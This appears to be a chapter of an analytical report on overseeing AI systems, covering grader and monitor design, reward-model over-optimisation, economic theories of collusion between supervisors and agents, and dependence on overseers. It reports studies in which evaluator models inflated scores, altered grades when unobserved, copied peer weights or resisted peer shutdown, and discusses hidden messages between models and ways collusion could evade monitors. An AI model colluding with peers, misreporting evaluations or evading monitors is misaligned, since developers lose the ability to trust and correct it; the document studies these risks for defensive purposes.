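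OpenAI therefore tries to keep grading separate from monitoring. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, say that automated graders should not see the system's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The developer can still tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The monitors do read the reasoning, and they now cover all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

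The idea is older than the guidelines. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, critical of the company, quotes a statement from December 2024 that OpenAI avoided putting direct optimisation pressure on its models' reasoning. The concern had spread beyond OpenAI by July 2025, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to consider how their decisions would affect whether monitors could use a model's reasoning.

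OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken its own policy by mistake, giving some graders access to the reasoning of recent models during training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with the analysis. The lack of obvious damage is reassuring, but it also means that a developer can't rely on the system's behaviour to reveal such a lapse and has to check what each grader receives.

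Separating the grader from the monitor also has drawbacks. A grader that can't see the reasoning may reward a good-looking answer even when the reasoning openly describes a shortcut. The monitor can flag the case, but someone must then repair the task, and Anthropic's staff fell behind on this kind of repair. The developer also has to pay to run a second overseer.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays readable either. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing each token of reasoning. This may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that links the loss of legibility to design, training methods, efforts to save computing power and greater ability. Earlier OpenAI work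 found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a developer under pressure to cut costs has a reason to choose the larger one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now measures how well monitors can read its models during training and before deployment, which should at least show when the models become harder to read.

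### Remedies and their costs

**Refreshing the reward model.** Once the system's outputs no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from, the developer can collect judgements of the new outputs and train another reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under reinforcement learning, using k reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance d, adds b × d × log k to true quality. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, true quality after a distance of 20 would be 2.0 with a single reward model and 10.3 with four used in turn.

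That prediction is generous because it assumes the last quarter of training is as productive as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of refreshes. Refreshing the reward model also does nothing about ordinary noise in the scores. The main burden is collecting new judgements. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. Four reward models would therefore need at least 8,000 comparisons between them, and the later ones would involve outputs from a more capable system, which are probably harder to judge. An AI judge could supply the comparisons cheaply, but it would have the same blind spots in every round.

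**Using several reward models.** One reward model may overrate an output that another scores correctly, so a developer can average their scores or use the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. The second study also found that they do not eliminate it. Shared errors are a likely reason. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, five reward models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, although scoring takes five times as much computation. Using the lowest score is safer than averaging, but a good, unusual answer then gets a low score if even one reward model underrates it.

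A developer can keep one overseer out of training and use it only to check the results. If the training score rises while the held-back overseer's score falls, training has started to make the system worse. Holding an overseer back doesn't improve the system by itself, and the judgements it is based on can't be used to train the system. The held-back overseer also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training, or both scores will rise together.

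A held-back test becomes less reliable only slowly if the developer uses it carefully. Choosing the best of ten training runs by their scores on it is a form of best-of-n selection, but with n = 10 the distance is only about 1.2, far short of the peak in the earlier example. Training directly on the test makes it unreliable much faster, though that can still be the right choice. After incidents with a model that worked alone for long periods, OpenAI built tests from the failures and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It would then need new tests to find what those had missed.

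**Limiting optimisation.** The least demanding remedy is to stop optimising early, which needs no new judgements and saves computing power. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting system instead. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting system, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests that a thousand times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 7 units of KL divergence.

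A developer who stops optimizing early gives up some improvement, and it is hard to know how much without an independent measure of quality. In the best-of-n example, stopping at d = 3 and overshooting to d = 7 both give a true quality of 2.1. The reward model's score would normally be higher at d = 7, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose d = 7.

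## Collusion between overseer and overseen

An overseer and the system it oversees collude when they act together to keep information from the developer. The overseer recognises misconduct but keeps quiet, either because the system offers it something in return or because the two want the same outcome. Better data or a different kind of model can reduce an overseer's mistakes, but neither helps much against collusion. Economists have modelled collusion in human organisations since the 1980s, in enough detail to work out when it is profitable and what it costs to prevent.

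### The engineer and the worker

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. In its example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner can count the pieces on delivery but can't base pay on their true quality, for instance because the faults come to light too late. So the owner hires a production engineer to examine a sample and report how many pieces are faulty, but the engineer can understate the number.

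If the owner can see every payment, they can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The owner pays the worker less when the engineer finds more faults, which gives the worker a reason to take care. Apart from the engineer's wage, the owner does as well as if they had examined the sample themselves.

Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by hiding faults, so even a small favour is enough to get a clean report. The owner could make the engineer's pay depend on the report too, but the engineer and the worker can pool their pay and choose whichever report pays them the most in total. If their combined pay falls as the number of reported faults rises, they report none. If it rises, they do better when there are more faults, and the worker has no reason to be careful.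 No pay scheme gets the owner useful information, so the owner would do better not to hire the engineer.

Tirole calls this an extreme example and gives two exceptions. First, if the owner can observe an outcome connected with quality, such as customers' complaints, the supervisor's pay can depend on it, which gives the supervisor a reason to put pressure on the worker. Second, collusion does no harm if the outcome is money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. The owner then takes a fixed sum and the supervisor keeps the rest, so the supervisor pays for every fault they hide. Few human supervisors could bear that much risk, and a monitoring model has no wealth to lose.

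In practice, side payments are rarely made in cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers. In return, the workers kept the shop free of trouble and blamed management rather than the foreman when things went wrong. A job can also serve as a side payment. Defence contractors hired civil servants they had dealt with, and could always claim to be hiring them for their talent.

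A supervisor could also make a deal with the owner, but Tirole argues that a deal with the worker is usually easier to keep. The worker knows how hard they worked, so they can tell whether the supervisor covered for them. The owner rarely knows enough to tell whether the supervisor was loyal. An AI system likewise often has information about its own actions that its developer lacks.

### The price of an honest report

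Collusion is easier to prevent when the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, as with a secure log file. The owner then has to pay at least as much for the evidence as the agent could pay to suppress it:

reward for an adverse report ≥ k × S

Here S is the agent's stake, the amount it would lose if the report got through, and k is the share of the value of the agent's payment that reaches the supervisor. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, note that most work following Tirole's simply assumes a cost of this kind on side deals.

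Suppose the worker would lose 100 from an adverse report. Suppose also that favours are 60% efficient, so the engineer gains 60 when the worker gives up 100 to do a favour. The worker can offer the engineer at most 60, so the owner must pay the engineer at least 60 for an adverse report. If favours were fully efficient, the owner would have to pay 100. That would equal the worker's loss, so the pair together would lose nothing from an adverse report.

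The condition also explains three ways in which Tirole expects organisations to respond to collusion. First, they keep relationships short, because a promise of future favours is worth little to someone who is about to leave. If rotation reduced k from 60% to 20%, a reward of 20 would be enough. Tirole's examples include mobile corps of French civil servants, anonymous referees at journals, and consulting firms, which have few later favours to hope for, although they are expensive and often see only part of what goes on. Second, organisations weaken incentives. Halving the worker's penalty halves the reward that the engineer needs, but it also gives the worker less reason to take care. Third, they replace the supervisor's judgement with impersonal rules. For example, a foreman might be forbidden to excuse a worker's absence even when only the foreman knows that the excuse is good.

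Each of these measures removes something that made the supervisor useful, such as long experience of the workshop or the freedom to make an exception. Rewarding adverse reports also gives the supervisor a reason to make false accusations, so the owner must be able to check the evidence. Tirole points out that a supervisor with the power to dismiss people can use it for blackmail.

### Deals that fail, deals made early and deals that nobody makes

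Tirole's engineer was worthless partly because the two colluders could agree easily. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied supervisors whose reports nobody can verify and found that they are still worth hiring if the agent has some private information. In their model, the agent knows its own production costs, while the supervisor has only a rough indication of them.

Collusion is harder when the supervisor doesn't know how much an agent would pay for a false report. In a simplified example, half of all agents would pay 100 and the other half only 40, and the supervisor can't tell which is which. Asking for 40 brings in 40 every time, while asking for 100 brings in 50 on average because only half the agents accept. The supervisor therefore asks for 100, and half the deals fail. A supervisor who knew each agent's limit could make every deal succeed.

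The owner therefore benefits from a supervisor who knows something about the agent, but not everything. A supervisor who knows nothing has nothing to report, while one who knows the agent's costs exactly can collude with the agent perfectly, as if they were one person. AI developers usually want the overseer to see as much of the system as possible. This helps if the overseer is honest, but it could make a dishonest overseer better at colluding with the system. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that colluders can enforce their agreements, so they probably overstate how well real colluders do.

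The agent may also pay the supervisor to stop looking before any evidence is found, a case considered by Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. To prevent this, the owner has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for an empty one. In the example above, suppose the engineer would find evidence in a quarter of inspections and each inspection takes effort worth 2 to the engineer. The worker expects to lose 25 per inspection and can offer favours worth 15 to prevent it. The reward must then be at least 68 rather than 60, so that the engineer's expected gain from inspecting (a quarter of 68, minus 2 for effort) is at least 15. If inspections took little effort and nearly always found evidence, the extra reward would be tiny, and Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the owner could then ignore this kind of collusion.

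Collusion can happen without a deal. *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) describes an auditor who hides bad news about a manager in order to be hired again. This requires that the manager can credibly threaten to dismiss the auditor, and that shareholders would not take the dismissal as a sign that something is wrong. Giving the auditor other duties makes collusion easier, because it provides innocent reasons for a dismissal. A lack of competition between auditors also makes collusion easier, because it makes the job more valuable.

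Bonuses for honest reports can backfire here because they too make the job more valuable and the overseer more afraid of losing it. Acemoglu finds that a flat fee combined with the threat of a lawsuit works better. Something similar can happen with monitoring models, even if they don't fear being replaced or try to avoid it. If the team whose work a monitor checks can replace it with one that raises fewer alarms, lenient monitors will remain in use.

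### What could one model offer another?

AI systems have no salaries, so the non-monetary favours in Tirole's examples are the better guide to how they might collude. Two models that review each other's code could trade approvals. A system that allocates computing power could favour its overseer's tasks, and one that helps to train the next monitor could try to preserve the current monitor's habits. The systems could also agree on terms secretly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites work by Motwani and colleagues in which language models exchanged secrets hidden in ordinary-looking text.

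The developer's reward is harder to translate to an AI monitor. A developer can give a monitor a high score in training for each correct report, but once the monitor is in use, it usually gets no scores, and what matters is the behaviour it learned in training. The condition is a useful guide for setting those scores, but it can't guarantee that the monitor will keep acting as if someone were still scoring its reports.

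An overseer that shares the system's aims may collude with it without being offered anything in return. Suppose an overseer cares 30% as much about what happens to the system as the system does. If the system would lose 100 by being reported, the overseer would lose 30 by reporting it, so the reward for reporting must be at least 30 even if the developer has blocked every possible favour. An overseer with exactly the same aims would need a reward of at least 100. Rotating overseers and limiting communication don't lower the required reward, because these measures target the exchange of favours and this kind of collusion doesn't involve any. To lower it, the developer would have to change what the overseer cares about or choose a different overseer.

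Collusion in Tirole's account depends on the parties meeting again, and a model that starts each task with no record of earlier ones can't return a favour. Developers can therefore keep relationships short far more easily than a government can rotate its civil servants. But agents that work for days often need notes on earlier tasks, and those notes can preserve a relationship. Erasing memory also does little to prevent collusion between copies of one model. If each copy can predict that the others will reason as it does, they may all stay silent without having met.

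### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

If very capable AI systems always colluded, there would be little point in using them to check each other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that nothing makes collusion inevitable and that developers can arrange systems so that it fails. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which repeats the argument, lists the conditions that help collusion and those that hinder it:

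| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| Plots that survive a defector | Plots that fail if anyone defects | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Set proposers against critics |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange work |
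| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can't observe | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No common knowledge of it | Train each system only on what its task requires |

Drexler points out that most of these arrangements are good engineering anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers would ask several systems and have others look for faults, though copies that always make the same decisions would count as only one critic. For large tasks, he proposes separate roles. AI systems would compete to suggest plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised agents would carry out small steps, while further systems would check that the work stayed within budget and followed the rules, and report to people.

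People who expect collusion reply that systems much more capable than their designers will notice if they would all do better by cooperating. They might do so without exchanging messages, since each could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Humans couldn't join such an arrangement, because they don't understand the systems well enough to know which promises the systems would keep. On this view, a designer who gives the systems incentives to betray each other is betting that none of them will find a way around those incentives.

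This reply is persuasive if the systems have long-term goals, understand their situation and expect the others to be like them. Drexler's design tries to prevent all three. A system that answers one question at a time and has little information beyond its task has less to gain from colluding. A system able to infer that others exist might also infer that some of them are assigned to expose it. A failed plot could leave it worse off than honesty would.

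It is less clear that developers would accept the restrictions. Leading models learn from much the same public text, so they share a lot of background knowledge. Agents are most useful when they can use the internet and remember what they have done, which makes communication hard to restrict. One large model may also outperform a collection of narrow ones. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so a single failure doesn't refute him, but a developer still has to find an arrangement that works. His case is strongest for large, varied groups with narrow tasks, and much weaker for two systems in a debate or one Claude model reviewing another's code.

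### Evaluators that protected their peers

Until recently there was little evidence on what a model does when an honest report would harm another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). The paper appears on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* reports that the study covered seven models and was published in the journal *Science* in April 2026, but it is probably mistaken about *Science*.

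In each test in *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, one model, the critic, had a job that affected another model, its peer. In one scenario, the critic had to grade a year of financial results from A to C under company guidelines. The results showed steady losses, so the honest grade was C, which meant the company would shut the peer down. In another, the critic scored 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the researchers had chosen outputs that should fail. Other scenarios gave the critic some control over the shutdown itself or the files that held the peer's weights.

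The critic had no instructions to protect the peer. It learned about their past work together from a company file, from both that file and its own instructions, or from a stored memory. The peer's trust score in the record was 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative history, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models worked out the relationship from documents they came across during the task.

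All eight models protected peers in some scenarios, sometimes by deliberately introducing errors into their assessments. Fortune describes critics that altered scores only when they thought nobody was watching. The models protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The 99% is the highest rate reported across all forms of peer-preservation, including interfering with shutdown and copying weights, so it isn't an estimate of how often evaluators inflate scores.

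The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and kind of peer. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With 50 runs, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about 14 points in either direction, so the Gemini gap probably has another cause. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, its results had also changed, possibly because Google had updated the model. A measurement of an overseer's honesty may therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

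The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the critics protected people and AI systems to a similar extent. This suggests that loyalty between AI systems isn't the explanation, and that the critics may be reluctant to cause serious harm to anyone they have worked with. Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, refused the task openly and described the shutdown as unethical. An open refusal still obstructs oversight, but the developer finds out about it.

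The behaviour doesn't appear to be simple confusion, at least in the Kimi models. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misconduct, the written reasoning included both a justification and an acknowledgement of a conflict with the instructions. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect its peer but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to, so asking an evaluator to reason more isn't a dependable remedy. Evidence from one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, suggests that further training isn't dependable either. In the replication, the summed rates of four kinds of misconduct were 16.3 after the model's first round of instruction training and 15.1 in its final version. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

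These were staged tests in which the critic knew that a bad grade would lead to a shutdown, and the models may have treated them as fiction. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the transcripts for inflated scores, though the replicators checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. Whether this is collusion is also debatable, since the peer made no request and gave nothing back. It is closest to the "mutual affection and respect" that Tirole counts among possible hidden transfers. Self-attribution bias, which makes models lenient towards their own actions, can also produce a favourable report without any agreement.

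The simplest lesson for a developer is that evaluators shouldn't know what depends on their marks, because they can't weigh a stake they don't know about against honesty. Hiding the peer's history should also help, since critics protected peers more often when the history was good, but they favoured peers even when it was bad.

### Borrowing from cartel law

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five families and propose a version of each for AI systems. Only a few have been through tests on models, and mostly in settings unlike oversight:

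| Human measure | Version for AI systems | Tests on models |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower scores, fewer tools or exclusion | Penalties on pricing algorithms |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity or a bounty for a system that reports others | A proposed rule for pricing algorithms |
| Monitoring and audits | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits, detectors that read internal activity | Detectors, on agents told to collude |
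| Market design | Hidden identities, limited communication, a mix of models | Mixed models, in markets |
| Governance | Separate control of the monitor, rotation, gradual release | None described |

Chica and colleagues simulated two-sided platforms whose pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices high without any agreement. A fine for charging more than the market average reduced this collusion, and large fines almost eliminated it. But prices are visible, so this is the easy case in Tirole's theory, where an observable outcome reveals the collusion. A code reviewer who deliberately stays silent about a security flaw looks the same as one who honestly missed it. Penalties also need a target that stays the same, and Idowu and colleagues point out that someone can slightly alter a punished model and present it as a new one.

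Leniency programmes for cartels offer immunity to the first member to confess. In a European case over truck prices, the manufacturer MAN escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. The offer works by making each member doubt that the others will stay silent. Suppose each of two colluders gains 40 if both stay silent, loses 100 if the other confesses first, and gains nothing by confessing first. Confessing is then the better choice for a colluder who thinks the other has more than about a 29% chance of confessing (40 ÷ 140). The offer might not create this doubt between two copies of one model. Systems could also collude and take turns confessing if the reward were large enough, or flood the developer with false reports that take a lot of work to check.

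Some evidence suggests that using varied systems reduces collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a finding by Keppo and colleagues that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and they ran on different algorithms. But those agents were competitors in a market, and an overseer has a different relationship with the system it checks. Limits on communication are hard to enforce. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* notes, for example, that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up their own unsanctioned message board.

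Collusion through hidden messages might be detectable from a model's internal activity. In a test called NARCBench, Rose and colleagues trained small classifiers on that activity, and these distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) argues that the result is misleading because only the colluding agents had been told to collude. The paper adds agents that get the same instruction and refuse it, and concludes that the classifiers mostly detect the instruction rather than the decision. A developer using them could therefore accuse agents that had refused to collude. The classifiers would also have had no such instruction to detect in Potter and colleagues' study, where nobody told the critics to protect their peers.

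Idowu and colleagues recommend, among other governance measures, keeping the team that trains agents for performance away from the settings that determine when a monitor raises an alarm. This removes the easiest way to select for a lenient overseer, without requiring anyone to know whether the models are colluding. Rotating overseers is also easy, but replacing one copy of a model with another copy of the same model would change very little.

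Random audits could help a developer detect and deter an overseer that hides problems. Suppose an overseer gains 60 by hiding a problem, and the developer has someone independent recheck a random 5% of the cases the overseer approved. To deter this, the penalty for hiding a problem must be at least 1,200 (60 ÷ 0.05) if the recheck always finds hidden problems, or 2,400 if it finds only half of them. The developer could also plant violations and count how many the overseer reports. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which agents deliberately disturb the environment to see whether coordination persists. Planted violations have to look real, because an overseer that behaves well only under observation would report the ones it recognised and keep quiet about the rest.

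## What dependence on the developer gains and costs

Dependence lets the developer test and correct the overseer. A developer that owns its monitor can recheck the monitor's approvals, plant violations, and retrain the monitor if it fails to report them. To do the same with a rival company's model or an outside evaluator, the developer would need the rival's or the evaluator's agreement. The costs of dependence are less obvious, and the most useful research on them is about kings and dictators.

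### The competence-control trade-off

The political scientists Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) observe in *Competence versus Control* that most governing is indirect. Governments work through intermediaries, which include agencies, local leaders, private bodies and international organisations. A government needs intermediaries because they have something it lacks, such as expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to carry out a policy. But an intermediary that the government can't easily do without has leverage, so it can stall or ask for something in return. The government can protect itself by choosing a weak intermediary or by restricting a strong one with rules, but the work then suffers.

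Their historical case is the Merovingian dynasty, which ruled the Franks from the fifth century. The kings let an official called the mayor of the palace run the royal household and, later, the kingdom. A good mayor managed the royal estates, kept the nobles content and led the army. This made him useful to the king, but it also gave him land, allies and soldiers. The family later known as the Carolingians made the office hereditary. By the eighth century the kings had little left except the title, and in 751 the mayor Pippin the Short deposed Childeric III and took the crown with the pope's approval.

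Standard agency theory treats delegation mainly as a problem of information, but Abbott and colleagues think the problem of power is more fundamental. Childeric already knew that the mayor ran the kingdom, and even perfect knowledge of the mayor's disloyalty would not have given him another army. A developer that discovers a serious fault in its only monitor may similarly have no alternative to it.

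They distinguish four modes of indirect governance by whether the governor gives the intermediary authority or uses authority the intermediary already has, and by whether the governor can command the intermediary afterwards. The last column applies these modes to AI oversight, which is an inference.

| Mode | Where the intermediary's authority comes from | Can the governor command it? | Political example | Nearest case in AI oversight |
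|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The governor | Yes | A government agency | A supervising model, or an employee |
| Trusteeship | The governor | No | An independent central bank | A safety board that management can't overrule |
| Co-optation | Its own standing | Yes | A local chief under colonial rule | A respected outsider who works under the developer's rules |
| Orchestration | Its own standing | No | A charity that an international body supports | An outside evaluator with access and the freedom to publish |

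Trusteeship gives up the means of correcting an agent that misbehaves, so it would look foolish if information were the only problem. It makes sense when the intermediary's value lies in its independence. People believe a central bank's promise to keep inflation down partly because the government can't order it to print money before an election. A developer can use a fully obedient overseer to find out how its system behaves, but the overseer's approval won't do much to reassure anyone else because it lacks that independence.

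The trade-off also helps explain why these arrangements are so often unstable. An intermediary that does well gets more work and gains experience from it, while the governor, who no longer does the work, gradually loses the ability to do it. The intermediary's leverage therefore grows, although nobody decided that it should. If the intermediary abuses that leverage, the governor tightens control or picks a more docile successor. The quality of the work then falls, and pressure builds again to find someone capable. A governor can also make matters worse by answering every failure with more rules when the rules caused the failures.

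Tight control by the developer could make an AI monitor less capable. A monitor with no internet access, few tools and no memory is hard to corrupt, but it can't look up whether an unfamiliar software package is malicious. Training can also make a monitor less accurate. If staff judge 80% of cases correctly and the monitor judges 90% correctly, retraining the monitor whenever it disagrees with staff will push its accuracy back towards 80% and make it less likely to catch their mistakes.

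### Loyal and less able viziers

Rulers sometimes choose a less competent minister on purpose. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, explain this without assuming that competent people are less loyal by nature. In their model, the ruler's enemies may try to win over the vizier, his chief minister. A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, so he knows when treason is safe, while an incompetent one can't judge this and stays loyal because betrayal is too risky.

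Suppose the vizier values loyalty at 10, successful treason at 30, and failed treason at −50. Half of all plots are strong. If he joins, a strong plot succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. No plot succeeds without him.

| Vizier | What he knows | Expected value of treason | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | The plot is strong | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 50 = 22 | Joins it |
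| Competent | The plot is weak | 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 50 = −42 | Stays loyal |
| Incompetent | Nothing about the plot | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10 | Stays loyal |

A harsher punishment is a poor remedy, because a ruler can punish traitors only if he survives. He survives one strong plot in ten, so the competent vizier would stay loyal only if he stood to lose more than 170, instead of 50, from failed treason. Rewards also have a weakness, because the vizier has to trust the ruler to give them after the danger has passed.

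The ruler then compares the value of good advice with the risk of losing the throne. If a competent vizier is worth an extra 20 a year and the throne is worth 200, the ruler loses 180 on average from each strong plot (0.9 × 200). He should choose the competent vizier only if the chance of a strong plot in a given year is below about 11% (20 ÷ 180). If the throne is worth 400, the threshold falls to about 6%. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak and vulnerable dictators to settle for mediocre viziers. In a later model, they show how the preference for loyalty can reinforce itself. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose, so he puts still more weight on loyalty, and the better-informed people around him can't prevent a disastrous decision.

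An able subordinate may also have other options. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be in each period, and that loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. A subordinate whose skills the next ruler would also want has less to fear from a change of ruler. This applies more readily to a developer's staff, who can find work elsewhere, than to a monitoring model.

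In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for exact forecasts. For AI oversight, it suggests that the dangerous kind of competence is knowing when a false report would go unnoticed. A developer that fears this would choose an older, weaker model as its monitor, but such a monitor can miss more. In Overman and Bayati's coding test, the weak overseers had no reason to shield the stronger model but were little help in spotting its dangerous patches.

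An overseer can have the skill the developer wants without the skill that would let it benefit from betraying the developer. For example, a small detector can be excellent at recognising stolen passwords without being able to work out who reads its alerts. General-purpose models usually have both skills, so the trade-off is probably most severe for automated investigators and other overseers that need broad judgement.

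### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who can overrule a subordinate will often rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal instead, because the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. This is sensible, since an alternative picked blindly could turn out much worse.

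The right to decide matters because nobody can write instructions for every case. A contract for a crop of peas, for example, may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) proposes incomplete contracts of this kind as a framework for understanding why AI systems depart from what their designers want. A developer's instructions to a monitor also leave cases uncovered, and whoever has real authority decides what to do in them.

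In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent looks for a good project and recommends one, while the principal also tries to learn which project is best. When the principal has formal authority, she can expect

value to the principal = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of learning

Here B is the value of the principal's favourite project, E is the chance that she learns enough to pick it herself, and e is the chance that the agent learns enough to recommend one. The last factor, α, measures how well their interests agree, as the share of B that she gets on average from the agent's favourite project. The agent has real authority when the agent is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

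To apply this to a monitor, suppose staff can recheck 1,000 verdicts a month. If the monitor produces 2,000 verdicts a month, they recheck half. If it produces 10,000, they recheck 10%, and if that volume then grows eightfold, as merged code per engineer did at Anthropic, they recheck 1.25%. The table leaves out the cost of learning and sets e at 0.9.

| Verdicts that staff recheck | Verdicts that the monitor in effect decides | Share of the best outcome if α = 0.9 | Share of the best outcome if α = 0.5 |
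|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.5% |
| 1.25% | 88.9% | 81.2% | 45.7% |

As the work outgrows its staff, the developer loses about 9 percentage points with a well-aligned monitor and about 27 with a poorly aligned one, even though the monitor's formal powers stay the same. Aghion and Tirole call this overload, and they argue that the best-designed organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because getting more done means losing some control.

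Staff can handle a large volume of verdicts by rechecking a random sample. Rechecking 1,000 gives a good estimate of α, however many verdicts the monitor produces. Sampling doesn't help if staff can't tell whether the verdicts in the sample are right. E is then close to zero for those cases and α is unknown, and hiring more reviewers of the same ability wouldn't change either.

Urgency also shifts real authority to the subordinate, because the superior has no time to investigate. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause the work when they are unsure about a critical alarm gives the monitor real authority to stop work in an emergency, and a developer probably wants it to have that authority. The monitor has the same authority when it raises no alarm, and rules about alarms don't affect that.

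Reviewers would keep more real authority if they started their own investigation before the monitor's verdict arrived, but the verdict would then make some of their work unnecessary. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, keeping the power to overrule weakens the agent's incentive to learn. The agent benefits from its effort only when the principal is uninformed, so its return on learning more is proportional to (1 − E), where E is the probability that the principal is informed. A principal who is informed half the time halves that return. Staff who see management override their rulings may well stop investigating. An AI monitor doesn't reduce its effort for this reason unless its training has taught it that effort goes unrewarded, so close supervision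 should reduce initiative less in an AI monitor than in people. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordination can reduce communication when the two sides' interests differ a lot, because the agent worries about how the principal will use the information. An overseer with its own aims might withhold information for the same reason, even if it receives no hidden favour from the system it checks.

### When the developer comes to depend on its overseer

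A developer has more formal control over a supervising model than any Frankish king had over his mayor of the palace. The developer can copy the model, run it a thousand times on the same case, restore last month's version or delete it, without the model's consent. Keeping this control depends on whether the developer can still tell when to use it and can still accept the consequences of using it. These are inferences from theories about people, and nobody has yet measured how far they hold for AI overseers.

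The decision to switch off a suspect overseer can be written as a simple rule. The developer should do it if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the overseer has a serious fault, H is the harm that fault would cause, and C is the cost of managing without the overseer until a replacement is ready. Set H at 100. When the monitor is new and staff can still do its job, C might be 5, so a 5% suspicion is enough. Once the company has built its work around the monitor, C might be 40, and the developer would keep running a monitor that it thought 35% likely to be faulty. It would be right to do so by this rule, which is how dependence can reverse without anyone behaving foolishly.

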